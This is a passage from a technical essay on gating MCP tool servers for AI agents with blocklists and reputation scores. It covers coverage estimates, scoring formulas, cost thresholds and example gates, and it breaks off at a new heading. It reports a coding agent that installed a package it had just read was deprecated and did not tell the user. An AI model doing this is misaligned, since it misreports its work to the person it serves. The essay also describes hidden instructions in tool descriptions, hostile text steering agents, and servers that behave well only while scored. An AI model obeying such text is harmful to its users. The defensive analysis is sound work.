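The two-list method gives an estimate of a few per cent for each vendor's coverage of these groups, but the true coverage may be higher because the vendors have different customers and may see different attacks. A customer who bought one of the feeds would still have missed almost everything in the other, so paying for a list doesn't guarantee coverage. These figures are years old and concern attackers' computers and files, so they can't be used to set a value of c for tool servers.

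*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) provides a newer measurement, from package registries. Its scanner, PyGuard, flagged 233 Python packages as malicious. Of these, 219 were in neither OSV nor the commercial database Snyk, and PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed all 219. At most 14 of the 233, or 6%, were already in either database. A blocklist with that coverage would reduce a 2% base rate of malicious servers only to 1.88%.

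The 6% is the share of malicious packages still on PyPI that the two lists cover, not the share of all malicious Python packages. PyPI removes many packages once someone reports them, so a new scan mainly finds those that earlier investigators missed. The figure is still informative for a gate, because people could install these packages and did so 39,420 times in three months.

The same paper found more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's mirrors, where other organisations host copies of the registry. A blocklist is more useful for packages installed from a mirror, because they may remain there after being removed from PyPI.

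### Testing a list on later discoveries

A vendor can make any blocklist look perfect by testing it on the same attacks its staff used to compile the list. Testing today's list on last year's attacks is nearly as misleading. A list that now includes LiteLLM 1.107.0 will catch it in every test, but the list could have protected users only if it had that entry during the 104 minutes when people could install the version from PyPI.

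A fair test of a blocklist starts with a copy saved on a fixed date. The tester then collects servers first reported after that date by sources that don't supply the list. The saved copy will probably catch few of them. It can catch one only if the list's own investigators had already found the server, or if an entry covers something broader than one server, such as a domain the attacker reused.

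Most gates update their lists, so the tester should also repeat the check with daily copies of the list. For each harmful server, the tester should look at the copy from the day an agent first tried to connect and see whether the server was on it. The coverage figure in the formula should be the share of harmful servers that were listed on that day.

It's safer to save these copies than to reconstruct them later from the dates in the records. The publication date on OSV's record for open-agents-ai is 19 May 2026, when Amazon made its report, but the OpenSSF repository didn't import that report until 26 May. A tester who relied on the publication date would credit the list with almost a week of protection that it didn't provide. Similarly, the current record for mcp-server-github covers every version, but before GitHub's advisory arrived in August it covered only the two that Amazon had examined.

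## Reading a reputation score

A blocklist entry means that somebody found the server harmful, but the meaning of a reputation score depends on the service that publishes it. Several companies and independent developers grade MCP servers, usually with a letter from A to F or a number out of 100, and they use words like "trust" for measurements that have little in common. A server with tidy code and a dead web address could correctly get an A from a service that grades code and an F from one that checks whether the server responds.

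### Three ways to grade a server

PointGuard AI, which sells a gateway for agents' connections, grades servers mainly on their source code and upkeep. Its report *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use* covers 36,527 servers on GitHub. Half of each grade depends on security. PointGuard scans the code for flaws, ranks them by severity and by how likely attackers are to use them, and looks for passwords left in the files. Another 30% depends on upkeep, which includes the license, the publisher's verified status and how quickly the developers resolve reported problems. The last 20% depends on downloads, likes, stars and forks. PointGuard gave 67% of the servers a D or an F, and fewer than 15% an A or a B.

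Because PointGuard adds these parts together, popularity can make up for insecure code. If each part were scored out of 100, a heavily downloaded server with 40 for security, 90 for upkeep and 100 for adoption would get 67 overall, while a little-used one with 80, 60 and 5 would get 59. PointGuard says it gave security half the weight because a popular server with a critical flaw is not a good server, but the weights alone don't prevent such a server from outscoring a safer one.

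Dominion Observatory mostly scores servers on whether they work. According to its *How Trust Scores Are Computed*, 60% of the score comes from agents' calls over the past 30 days: how often they succeed, how long they take, what errors they return and whether the server is up. The other 40% comes from static details, such as the documentation and whether the server has a GitHub repository. By the time of Dominion Observatory's *What Is an MCP Server Trust Score?*, dated 27 May 2026, the split had moved to 70% and 30%.

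A change like this matters to anyone who uses a fixed cut-off. A server with 60 for its calls and 90 for its static details would get 72 under the first formula and 69 under the second. According to *dominion-observatory MCP server*, a directory entry for Dominion's lookup tool, scores above 70 indicate a reliable server, so this one would lose that status even if its conduct stayed the same.

mcp-trust, an open-source project, gives each server two ratings and keeps them apart. Glama's *MCP Trust Registry* describes how a scan produces a danger grade from A to F. A critical finding puts a ceiling on the grade, so good results elsewhere can't average it away. The second rating, for transparency, is high, medium or low. It depends on how many of the server's tools carry annotations, which are labels that declare, for example, that a tool only reads data. The maintainer explains that a low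 grade with low transparency means "cannot verify safe", not "known dangerous".

The three also differ in coverage. In October 2026, Dominion had call data for only 311 of the 47,557 projects it indexed, according to its directory listing, *Dominion Observatory*. The makers reported all the figures in the table themselves.

| | PointGuard AI | Dominion Observatory | mcp-trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Code flaws, upkeep, popularity | Success, speed and uptime of calls; static details | Scan findings; tool annotations |
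| Weights | 50% security, 30% upkeep, 20% adoption | 70% calls, 30% static details | None, because the two ratings stay separate |
| Coverage | 36,527 servers | 311 with call data | 23 published grades, 8 withheld |
| Plausible use | Finding weak or neglected code | Avoiding servers that fail or stall | Spotting dangers that a scan can detect |

Other graders measure different things. GitGenAI's *Trust Scorecard methodology* describes a score based only on what registries publish about a server, without scanning its code, observing its behaviour or checking for known flaws. wmcp.sh graded 6,762 servers from A to F on five dimensions, including how well they follow the MCP specification. Dominion Observatory's *Comparing MCP Trust Scoring Platforms* points out that Glama rates how clearly a server describes its tools, so a well-described tool can score high even if every call to it returns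 an error. Dominion competes with Glama, but this point follows from what Glama measures.

A company that switches scoring services therefore can't keep the same cut-off score. Averaging several grades doesn't help much either, because the average of a code grade and an uptime grade doesn't predict anything specific.

### Why a bad grade doesn't mean a malicious server

Most of the grade depends on a server's flaws, upkeep and popularity, and an honest beginner's server can score badly on all three. PointGuard's 67% is therefore not the share of servers that would attack their users.

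The figure itself limits how much a D or an F can reveal about malice. Among the servers that PointGuard graded,

chance that a D or F server is malicious = (share of malicious servers with a D or F × base rate) / 0.67.

Two thirds of all servers get a D or an F, so those grades can't single out a rare group. Even if every malicious server got one of them, a D or an F would multiply the chance that a server is malicious by only 1/0.67, or about 1.5. If 2% of all servers are malicious, the chance for a server with a D or an F would be at most 3%.

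PointGuard makes a stronger claim for its grades. It calls a D or an F a direct signal of exposure to attacks in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the agent. But it doesn't list a check of tool descriptions among its inputs. A server could have clean code, an active developer and hidden instructions in a tool description, and a scan for ordinary software flaws might find nothing wrong.

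The software security company Snyk scanned 3,984 agent skills from a marketplace called ClawHub and found at least one critical issue in 534 of them, or 13.4%. Human reviewers then confirmed that 76 skills contained malicious instructions. Even if all 76 were among the 534, only about one in seven skills with a critical issue was confirmed malicious. Skills are mostly text and MCP servers are programs, so the ratio may be different for servers.

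A low grade can still be a good reason to refuse a server, because attackers can exploit an honest developer's mistakes. But a team that treats a D as evidence of an attack will waste time on investigations and accuse many careless developers of malice.

### Scoring a server from its own record

A company can also score servers from its own experience of calling them. The obvious method is to divide the number of good calls by the number of all calls, but this gives a perfect score after a single good call and no score at all before the first. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for online markets that avoids both problems:

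score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

The formula initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each good call makes higher rates more likely, and each bad call makes lower rates more likely. The score is the average of the resulting distribution, called a beta distribution. It equals the share of good calls after adding one imaginary good call and one imaginary bad call to the server's record.

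| Record | Score | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 3 good | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| 79 good, 19 bad | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.87 |

A server that nobody has called gets the same score, 0.5, as one that fails half its calls. Three good calls are enough for 0.8, but a server with that record might still fail more than half the time, so the score must be shown with the number of calls. A gate could also use the bottom of the range instead of the average, which would rank the three servers that score 0.8 in a sensible order. Dominion's lookup tool at least returns the score with the server's success rate and the number of agents that have used it.

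A server's old calls may not reflect how it behaves now, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the previous totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new rating arrives. In one of their examples, 25 good ratings are followed by 25 bad ones. The final score is 0.50 with no forgetting and 0.14 with a factor of 0.9, which is much closer to the server's current behavior. The disadvantage is that at 0.9 the totals never exceed the equivalent of ten ratings, so even a server that has never failed can't score above 0.92.

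Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to transactions of higher value, so that many trivial ones don't dominate the rating. For tool servers, a thousand weather lookups would then count for less than a thousand payments. The formula doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

It also doesn't help decide which calls were good. A host can easily see whether a call returned an answer in the right format, but not whether the server also sent a copy of the data to someone else. postmark-mcp, the email package that turned malicious, presumably still delivered the messages it leaked, so a host that counted deliveries would have scored it as highly as before.

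### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a server has handled n calls without a failure, and every call has the same unknown chance q of failing. The chance of n clean calls in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n for large n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 1% after 300 clean calls, below about 0.1% after 3,000, and below about one in 10,000 after 30,000. The approximation is inaccurate for very short records. By the exact calculation, three clean calls rule out only failure rates above 63%.

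A reputation score predicts accidental failures well. A server with an unreliable database connection fails more or less at random, so its past calls are a fair sample of its future ones. But a malicious operator chooses when to misbehave. She can answer every weather query honestly while she waits for a call that contains bank details or comes from a particular company. Even thirty thousand honest answers about the weather don't predict how she'll handle that call.

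A dishonest operator may be able to recognise a scoring service's test calls. A service that tests thousands of servers is likely to send similar calls from the same few addresses, with nothing in them worth stealing. An operator who noticed the pattern could behave perfectly during every test. More test calls would then raise her score without making her server safer. Calls with realistic data from varied addresses would be harder to recognise.

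### Popular servers that nobody maintains

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a pattern that security researchers at Glow Labs call MCPhantom, in which AI coding agents install MCP servers that their developers have abandoned. In one example, an agent that needed a server for GitHub chose an old reference server from Anthropic over the one GitHub maintains. The Anthropic server is in an archived repository that will get no more security updates.

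Glow studied transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, one whose makers advise against using it. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the name from its model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package. Since Glow looked only at these sessions, the figures don't show how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers. The pattern appeared with several coding agents and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

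The researchers found four high-severity flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who gets the agent to read malicious text can make the server start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow has not seen anyone exploit the flaws.

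These packages don't belong on a malware blocklist, because their developers meant no harm. They would fit better on a list of security flaws, but the four flaws have no CVE numbers, the standard identifiers that many scanners rely on. npm removes packages that contain malware, but Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, found no case of it removing one for a vulnerability. The owners can't easily withdraw them either. npm doesn't let an owner remove a package that has co-owners, that other public packages depend on, or that people downloaded 300 or more times in the past week. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week.

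A popularity score would favour these packages. Glow counted more than 17.3 million downloads of them from npm since July 2025, and five are among npm's 100 most popular MCP packages. ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-puppeteer* lists 78,514 downloads in a month for the Puppeteer server alone, counted about two months after its last release. Some of these downloads may only show which package names a model memorised, whereas downloads normally suggest that people have tried a package and kept using it. The publisher's reputation wouldn't help, because the packages come from the official MCP account.

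Measures of upkeep would do better. trustmcp, a checker distributed through PyPI, checks how many days have passed since a package's last release, which would count against all of these servers. Release age is a crude test because a small program may be finished and need no updates, but a gate can also check whether the repository is archived and whether npm marks the package as deprecated. The gate has to enforce the result itself, because an agent can ignore a warning. In one session that Glow examined, the agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

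### Manufactured reputation

The people behind FakeGit, a campaign that spread malware through fake GitHub projects, fabricated a good record from scratch. Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) traces about 7,600 malicious repositories to about 6,600 GitHub profiles.

The attackers often began by copying real projects or developers. One of their repositories took the name and presentation of awesome-claude-skills, a collection with more than 67,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The copy had only 63 stars and 18 forks (copies that other users make of a project), but that was enough to look established to someone who hadn't seen the original. The attackers also copied the profile of a real developer, Naveenkm07, and published a malicious MCP server as Naveenkm007.

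Copying is also an easy way to deceive a scoring service. A copy keeps the original's clear instructions, good documentation and well-written code, so a service that grades those things might give it nearly the same grade. The malware can be elsewhere. One fake server for Databricks, a data platform, advertised 263 tools, but its download button led to a ZIP file that contained no MCP server, only a short launcher, a program for running scripts, and a malicious script disguised as a text file. To find it, a scan would have to open the file that users run.

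Island doesn't explain where the stars came from. jacobsantos.pages.dev's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* mentions fabricated star counts in another campaign that spread the same malware, SmartLoader, so the attackers may well have faked these stars too. Requiring a thousand stars would have kept out all ten repositories Island lists as examples, since none had more than 90. It would also keep out most new servers by honest developers and give attackers a reason to fake more stars.

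Attackers sometimes needed very few stars to get AI assistants to recommend their servers. A malicious server for Walmart had only five, but when Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini listed it first and ChatGPT recommended it as the best place to start.

The campaign had more than 600 listings in registries such as LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had collected them automatically. Some registries reproduced the attackers' instructions in full, including the link to the malware. A scoring service that treated each listing as a separate endorsement would have counted the same claim several times. Jøsang and Ismail allow scores to be added together only if their sources are independent, and four registries that copy the same GitHub page are one source.

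User ratings can also be manipulated. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built through honest sales and by rating each other. Even honest users may not rate candidly. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research that found that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that the ratings buyers and sellers gave each other were highly correlated. This suggests that people returned favours and feared retaliation. When almost all ratings are positive, a score of 98% might be unremarkable.

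Reports from agents could have the same problem. Dominion's score includes outcomes that agents report, and a server's developer could run her own agents that report only success. Dominion labels each piece of data by its source, so a customer can at least separate its own probes from outsiders' reports. Jøsang and Ismail also discount each rating according to the rater's own reputation, so a rater with no record has no influence. This stops a crowd of new accounts, but not a group that has built up good ratings. The method also assumes that nobody can change identity, a problem that Jøsang and Ismail don't solve.

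### What to ask of any score

Before relying on a score, a company should ask what outcome it predicts, such as "this server will answer at least 95% of calls next month" or "nobody will find malicious code in this release within a year". If the maker can't name an outcome, or names only "trust", nobody can tell whether the score is right.

The next thing to check is the evidence behind the score, including how much there is for this server. Kumar, who built Dominion, reports in *How to vet an MCP server before your AI agent calls it* that most of the servers Dominion could measure scored in the low 40s out of 100. Elsewhere, Dominion gives an average of 64.3 for the whole ecosystem. The figures may differ because they were calculated on different dates, or because the average includes servers that have documentation but no call data. A customer who compares a server with "the average" needs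 to know which servers it includes.

The evidence should also be recent and concern the release that the agent will run. mcp-trust marks grades as stale after 90 days, but its maintainer stopped the weekly scans on 11 July 2026. Unless someone has scanned the servers since, every published grade passed that limit by 9 October. Descriptions of the evidence can change too. In an earlier version of the project's description, Socket's *mcp-trust*, the maintainer said the grades came from scans in isolated containers with no network access. The newer description lists those conditions as unknown for local servers' grades.

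It also matters who pays for the score. PointGuard sells a gateway that would block the servers it gives failing scores, so alarming results help its business. Kumar fairly objects that a marketplace can't neutrally rate the servers it hosts, but Dominion sells server developers a "verified" badge for $29. Although that doesn't show that payment affects any score, a customer should ask whether a developer who buys the badge can fail, and how many have. mcp-trust is free and has a single maintainer, which avoids this conflict but may be why its scans stopped.

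Finally, a tester can check a score against later incidents, as with a blocklist, by saving a copy of the scores and comparing it with later discoveries. PointGuard gave 67% of all the servers a D or an F, so if 40 servers turned out to be harmful within a year and 27 of them had one of those grades, the grade would have done no better than chance. A score that claims to be a probability should also be calibrated. Of the servers that it gives a 90% chance of staying harmless, about 90% should do so. PointGuard, Dominion and mcp-trust report neither test in their descriptions of their methods.

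Testing whether a reputation score is accurate requires incidents that investigators found without using the score. If they examine F-rated servers more closely than A-rated ones, they'll find more harm among the F-rated servers, and the score will look accurate even if it is worthless.

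## Combining the two in one gate

A gate can use both a blocklist and a reputation score if it checks them in a fixed order. In the pseudocode below, "hold" means the gate doesn't connect for now and repeats the lookup later.

```
check(server):
    id = package, version and hash, or full address
    match = blocklist lookup for id
        lookup failed          -> HOLD
        match, no exception    -> REFUSE
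    score, evidence = score lookup for id
        lookup failed          -> HOLD
        too little evidence    -> policy for unknown servers
    risk  = estimated chance of malice at this score
    limit = highest acceptable risk for this server's tools
        risk below limit       -> ADMIT
        otherwise              -> REFUSE, or ADMIT with fewer tools
    always: log id, match, score, evidence, limit, decision, reason
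```

The gate checks the blocklist first because the lookup needs only the server's identifier. This lets the gate refuse a known malicious server without running its start command or sending it a request.

The gate's limit depends on what a server's tools can do, which may not be visible yet. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) separates what a catalogue shows before any contact from what a server shows once connected, such as its tool descriptions. Servers that require a login show no tools beforehand, because the login comes before the opening exchange is complete. In *State of MCP Security*, Cyber Craft reports that about 800 of the 1,529 remote servers it tried from the official registry refused access without a login. For such servers, the gate should use its strictest limit until someone logs in with a test account and reads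 the tool list. A local server that runs unconfined also needs a strict limit, whatever tools it lists, because it has all the user's privileges.

The gate needs the amount of evidence behind each score as well as the score itself. CraftedTrust, Cyber Craft's scoring service, labels each scan with a depth from 1 to 4. CraftedTrust's *Evidence Standards* says that at depth 1 the service has only basic listing information. A gate could reasonably treat a server scored at that depth as unscored.

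The log should preserve the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision, since the list and the score may both change later. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate made by the company Enclawed that links its log entries by hash, so altering an old entry leaves a detectable break. Users also need to know why a server was blocked. Claude Code shows an error when someone tries to add a blocked server, but if a new rule blocks a server that is already set up, the server silently disappears from the user's list. Anthropic advises administrators to tell users which servers are blocked.

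### Why a blocklist match should be final

Some scoring services treat a match with a known threat as one factor among several. Cyber Craft lists seven factors behind CraftedTrust's score, including "Known Threat Match", the publisher's reputation and the security of the connection. It doesn't give their weights. If the weights were equal, a server that got zero on the known-threat factor and full marks on the other six would score about 86 out of 100. CraftedTrust labels any score of 80 or more "Trusted".

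CraftedTrust later moved to 12 weighted categories. One of them, tool integrity, covers hidden instructions and tampering and is worth 10 points. A server with zero for tool integrity could still score 90, an A, and CraftedTrust describes no rule that would prevent this. In *We Scored 5,154 MCP Servers. Here's the Trust Distribution*, Cyber Craft reports that its own server scored 81 despite zeros for code transparency and publisher trust. Those zeros are no sign of malice, but adding up the categories in the same way would hide a worse failure.

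Giving the known-threat factor more weight creates another problem. The factor would need more than 40% of the total to keep a known threat with otherwise perfect scores below 60. Every server that nobody had caught yet would then automatically get more than 40 points.

The other factors are also weak evidence of whether a match is correct. Suppose 95% of a blocklist's entries are right, so the odds that a listed server is malicious are 19 to 1. Lowering that risk to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, would require good qualities that are 19 × 99, or about 1,900, times as common among harmless servers as among malicious ones. Tidy code and a secure connection fall far short of that ratio, and an attacker can easily supply both.

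A hard cap on a server's grade works just as well as a separate blocklist check if every gate's threshold is above the cap. SpiderRating's *Methodology* describes a cap that forces the grade to F for any critical security issue, however good the rest of the score is. But a cap at B, which the scanner Sentinel applies to some servers with serious flaws, wouldn't stop a server at a gate that accepts B. A capped grade may also change only when the service next scans the server, while a gate that queries the blocklist itself can use a new entry immediately. And an F could mean either malware or a careless mistake, which call for different responses.

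A more serious objection is that blocklists contain mistakes. A gate that treated every match as final would have refused FastAPI while OSV wrongly listed it as malware. A company that can't wait for a correction needs a way to make an exception, but a high reputation score shouldn't create one automatically. A reviewer should examine the evidence behind the entry and record why it is wrong. The exception should cover one release and one blocklist entry, and expire on a set date. If another investigator lists the same release for a different reason, the gate should refuse it again.

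Claude Code has no separate way to make exceptions. Anthropic's rule is that "Nothing overrides a denylist match", so an administrator who wants to allow a blocked server has to remove or narrow the denylist entry. This keeps the rule simple, but the administrator should record the reason for the change, or a colleague may restore the entry.

### How much risk to accept

Let p be the chance that a server is malicious, H the harm from admitting a malicious server, and B the value lost by refusing a harmless one. Admitting the server costs pH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)B. Admitting it is therefore the better choice when

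pH < (1 − p)B, which gives p < B / (B + H).

Suppose refusing a useful server costs a company $1,000 in staff time. If a malicious server that looks up public data could do $9,000 of harm, then H = 9B and the gate should admit servers with a risk below 10%. If the server can read company mail and the harm could be $99,000, then H = 99B and the limit is 1%.

This is a standard result in machine learning. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the same fraction from that principle, with the cost of a false alarm in place of B and the cost of a miss in place of H.

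The limit is only as accurate as the estimates of B and H, and H is hard to estimate. When H is much larger than B, the limit is close to B/H, so a company that underestimates the harm tenfold will set its limit about ten times too high. B is easier to estimate, but it depends on the alternatives. If the company has already approved another server that does the same job, it loses almost nothing by refusing this one, so B and the limit are both close to zero.

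A company can also reduce H by allowing only some of a server's tools. Metere's gate does this for Google's Gmail server, letting the agent search messages and create drafts. If hostile text gets the agent to request a tool that deletes everything, the gate blocks the request before it reaches the network. Metere acknowledges that this doesn't stop a malicious server from misusing the tools that remain. For example, a server that can search mail can still copy what it finds.

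The same reasoning applies to software other than tool servers. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) proposes stricter admission requirements for outside software that has more authority. It includes MCP servers because many of them expose company data or can take actions.

### Turning a score into a risk

The formula needs a probability, and a score of 75 out of 100 doesn't mean a 25% chance that the server is malicious. *To do or not to do* (2021) makes the general point that a cost-based threshold requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases. To calibrate a score, a company has to find out how many past servers with similar scores turned out to be malicious.

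Suppose investigators followed 10,000 scored servers for a year and found 200 of them malicious. All of these servers had passed the blocklist before they got their scores.

| Score | Servers | Later found malicious | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 60 to 79 | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| 0 to 59 | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |

A score is useful only if some of its possible values would change the gate's decision. With a 1% limit, the gate would admit only servers that score 80 or more. With a 10% limit, it would admit servers with any score, so there would be no point in fetching the score.

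These risks also depend on the base rate, which is 2% in the example. If only 0.2% of the servers that reach a company's gate are malicious, and malicious servers are spread across the scores in the same proportions, the risk for the lowest scores falls from 6% to about 0.6%. The gate could then admit even those servers under a 1% limit. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a main benefit of calibrated probabilities is that users can adjust their decisions when costs or base rates change, without building a new model.

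A company doesn't need an exact risk for every score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that a score can be calibrated at the threshold alone, because every other case is decided by whether it ranks above or below the threshold. A company that uses limits of 1% and 10% can therefore focus on finding the scores that correspond to those risks. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the cost formula still gives the best decision if a calibrated score is the only information available.

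Finding the score that corresponds to 1% still takes a lot of data. By the 3/n rule for clean records, investigators would have to follow about 300 servers with similar scores, and find none malicious, to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. In Cyber Craft's first survey, 36 of 105 publicly reachable servers scored 80 or more. Even if all 36 proved harmless, the risk for such servers could be as high as 8%, which is within a 10% limit but above a 1% limit.

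Until better data exist, most companies will have to estimate the risks by judgement. They should still write the estimates as percentages, because a colleague can dispute "we think this grade means a 3% risk" more easily than "we require a B".

### Four servers at the gate

The table below uses the risks from the example and the two limits from the cost formula.

| Lookup result | Tools that look up public data (10% limit) | Tools that reach private data or take actions (1% limit) |
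|---|---|---|
| On the blocklist | Refuse | Refuse |
| Good score, 0.5% risk | Admit | Admit |
| Poor score, 6% risk | Admit | Refuse, or admit with fewer tools |
| No score | Use the policy for unknown servers | Use the policy for unknown servers |
| Failed lookup | Hold and retry | Hold and retry |

OSV lists every version of the npm package `mcp-server-github` as malicious, so the gate refuses it and logs the entry's number. The gate never fetches the package's reputation score, so downloads or stars can't override the refusal.

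**Context7** looks up software documentation and isn't on the blocklist in this example. Sentinel, which has graded 28 popular MCP servers by scanning their code, gives it 98 out of 100 and an A. The 10% limit applies, and the gate admits the server. Given the risks in the table, the gate would have admitted it even with a poor score. Sentinel's grade covers one revision of the code, so a gate that relies on the grade should check that the company is installing that revision.

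Microsoft's file converter, **markitdown**, scores 94 with Sentinel, but a serious flaw caps its grade at B, the lowest on the list. One of its tools fetches whatever address it receives, so hostile text could get an agent to open pages on the internal network of the company running the agent. The flaw doesn't make Microsoft more likely to be malicious, so the company can instead use the same formula with the risk that someone exploits the flaw. Internal pages are private, so the 1% limit applies. If the risk is higher than that, the gate can admit the converter without network access, so it handles only local files.

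**playwright-mcp** is Microsoft's server for controlling a web browser. By Sentinel's estimate it has about six million installs a week, far more than any other server on the list, but Sentinel withholds its grade because the code for its tools is in a separate package. The gate should record "no score" and use the policy for unknown servers. Treating the missing grade as zero would block one of the most popular MCP servers, and treating it as a pass would admit any server that Sentinel can't analyse.

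An A from Sentinel is weak evidence on its own, because 26 of the 28 graded servers have one. The archive of retired official MCP servers scores 100, although nobody maintains it. A gate that uses Sentinel's grades should therefore also check whether a project is still active.

### Claude Code and Microsoft's toolkit

Claude Code's gate uses lists but no reputation score. Before it loads a server, it merges the lists from the organisation's and the user's settings, then checks the denylist, then the allowlist. If nobody has set an allowlist, every server that isn't on the denylist loads.

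Users can always add to the denylist, so they can block even a server that their organisation provides. They can also add to the allowlist, and so approve a server that their organisation hasn't, unless an administrator turns on a setting that ignores their entries.

A gate like this is predictable and needs no calibration, but it treats all unlisted servers alike. With an allowlist, it refuses both a well-documented server from a known company and a day-old package from a stranger, and with only a denylist, it admits both.

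Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* describes a gate in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit that does use scores. The gate makes six checks and stops at the first failure. After confirming that an agent has an identity, it checks whether that identity or the requested tool is blocked. It then compares the agent's score with the minimum for the tool. The remaining checks cover the agent's permissions and how often it has called the tool. In Microsoft's sample settings, the minimum is 300 out of 1,000 by default and 800 for writing files, and no score is high enough to run shell commands.

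This is close to the order in the pseudocode, with stricter requirements for more dangerous tools, but the score is for the agent that makes the call. The gate protects tool servers from untrustworthy agents and could let a malicious server through. Another part of the toolkit scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, but it doesn't give the server a reputation score. To screen servers, a company could keep the sequence of checks and replace the agent's score with the server's.

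It would also have to change the starting score. Microsoft gives a new agent 500, which is above the sample minimum of 300, so an agent with no record passes most checks on its first day. The toolkit's minimums aren't estimates of risk either, and Microsoft's description doesn't connect a score of 800 with a particular chance of harm.

In both Claude Code and Microsoft's gateway for tool calls, a deny entry overrides an allow entry, but an empty allowlist has opposite effects. In Claude Code, it blocks every server except the organisation's own and a few built-in ones. Under Microsoft's draft specification, *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), it permits every tool. Waxell's *MCP Server Allowlist Policy*, the documentation for another commercial gate, also treats an empty list as no restriction and warns customers about this. An administrator who copied an empty allowlist from Claude Code into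 either of the other two could accidentally allow everything.

### CAMP, a browser gate from 2012

There are no published measurements of how many malicious servers any of these MCP gates stops in use. Such data does exist for an older system that Google built to check downloads in its Chrome browser. *CAMP* (Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's design and evaluates it with data from February to July 2012, when about 200 million people used it.

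The browser first compared a download's address with a list of known malware sites. If it found no match and the file was of a type that could do harm, the browser checked a list of trusted websites and software publishers. About 70% of downloads needed no further check. For the rest, the browser sent Google details such as the file's hash, address and signature, but not the file itself. Google's server classified the file as benign, malicious or unknown, and the browser warned the user about the last two.

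CAMP used a small set of rules, any one of which could trigger a warning, instead of averaging its evidence. For example, a rule could use the share of a website's downloads that were malicious, along with the total number of downloads. Rules based on a website's record caught less than 20% of malicious files when Google set them to be right at least 95% of the time. All the rules together caught about 70%. Google preferred this design to a more complex model because its staff could see which rule had caused a false alarm. They also kept a list of exceptions that could override any verdict.

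The system received eight to ten million requests a day and found about five million malicious downloads a month that the blocklist had missed. It wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of harmless files, and its overall accuracy was 98.6%.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on these numbers malware made up only about 2.6% of requests, so a system that never warned anyone would have been about 97% accurate. If CAMP flagged 1% of the harmless files in nine million daily requests, nearly 90,000 of its 200,000 to 300,000 daily warnings would be false. Some warnings counted as false may have been correct, because Google judged them with its own analysis tool, which was designed to avoid false alarms and missed some malware. In a test of 1,100 files that the tool had called clean, 12% were flagged by at least a fifth of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal ten days later, though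 many of these were adware, which the tool deliberately ignored.

The score added protection against a malware campaign in February 2012, in which attackers used more than 13,000 web addresses in about two weeks. Half were active for less than seven minutes, too short for most blocklists to catch them. CAMP classified the files as unknown and warned users anyway, before Google had obtained any samples.

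CAMP is encouraging evidence for combining a blocklist with reputation, but a company can't expect the same results from an MCP gate. Google had billions of records about websites and files, while a company's gate may check a few dozen new servers a month. Chrome users could also keep a file despite the warning, so a false alarm did them less harm than a refusal would have.

### When the list and the score share a source

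Many scoring services check public lists of malware and security flaws, such as OSV, and a gate may use the same lists as its blocklist. A server that isn't in OSV would then pass the blocklist check and also get full marks for having no known threats. Both results come from the same lookup, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

Suppose the base rate is 2% and OSV covers 30% of harmful servers. As in the earlier coverage example, an unlisted server has a 1.41% risk of being harmful. If a scoring service only checks OSV again, the risk is still 1.41%. But a gate that treated the score as an independent check with the same coverage would apply the formula a second time and get 0.99%. With a 1% limit, it would wrongly admit the server.

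An error can also count twice. Suppose OSV lists a harmless package by mistake and then withdraws the entry. The gate's blocklist no longer contains the package, but the package's score may stay low until the scoring service scans it again. A reviewer who approves an exception should therefore check whether the same entry also lowered the score.

CAMP had a more complicated version of this problem because its records for each website included both requests for files that Google already knew to be malicious and requests that CAMP itself had flagged. An early mistake could therefore have made later warnings about the same website more likely. Abu Rajab and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

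The simplest solution is to estimate the risk associated with each score using only servers that have passed the blocklist, as in the calibration example. If the score adds nothing to the list, high-scoring and low-scoring servers in this group will be malicious equally often. A company without enough data for this can ask the scoring service for the separate parts of its score and leave out the part that comes from the shared list.

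### When a lookup fails

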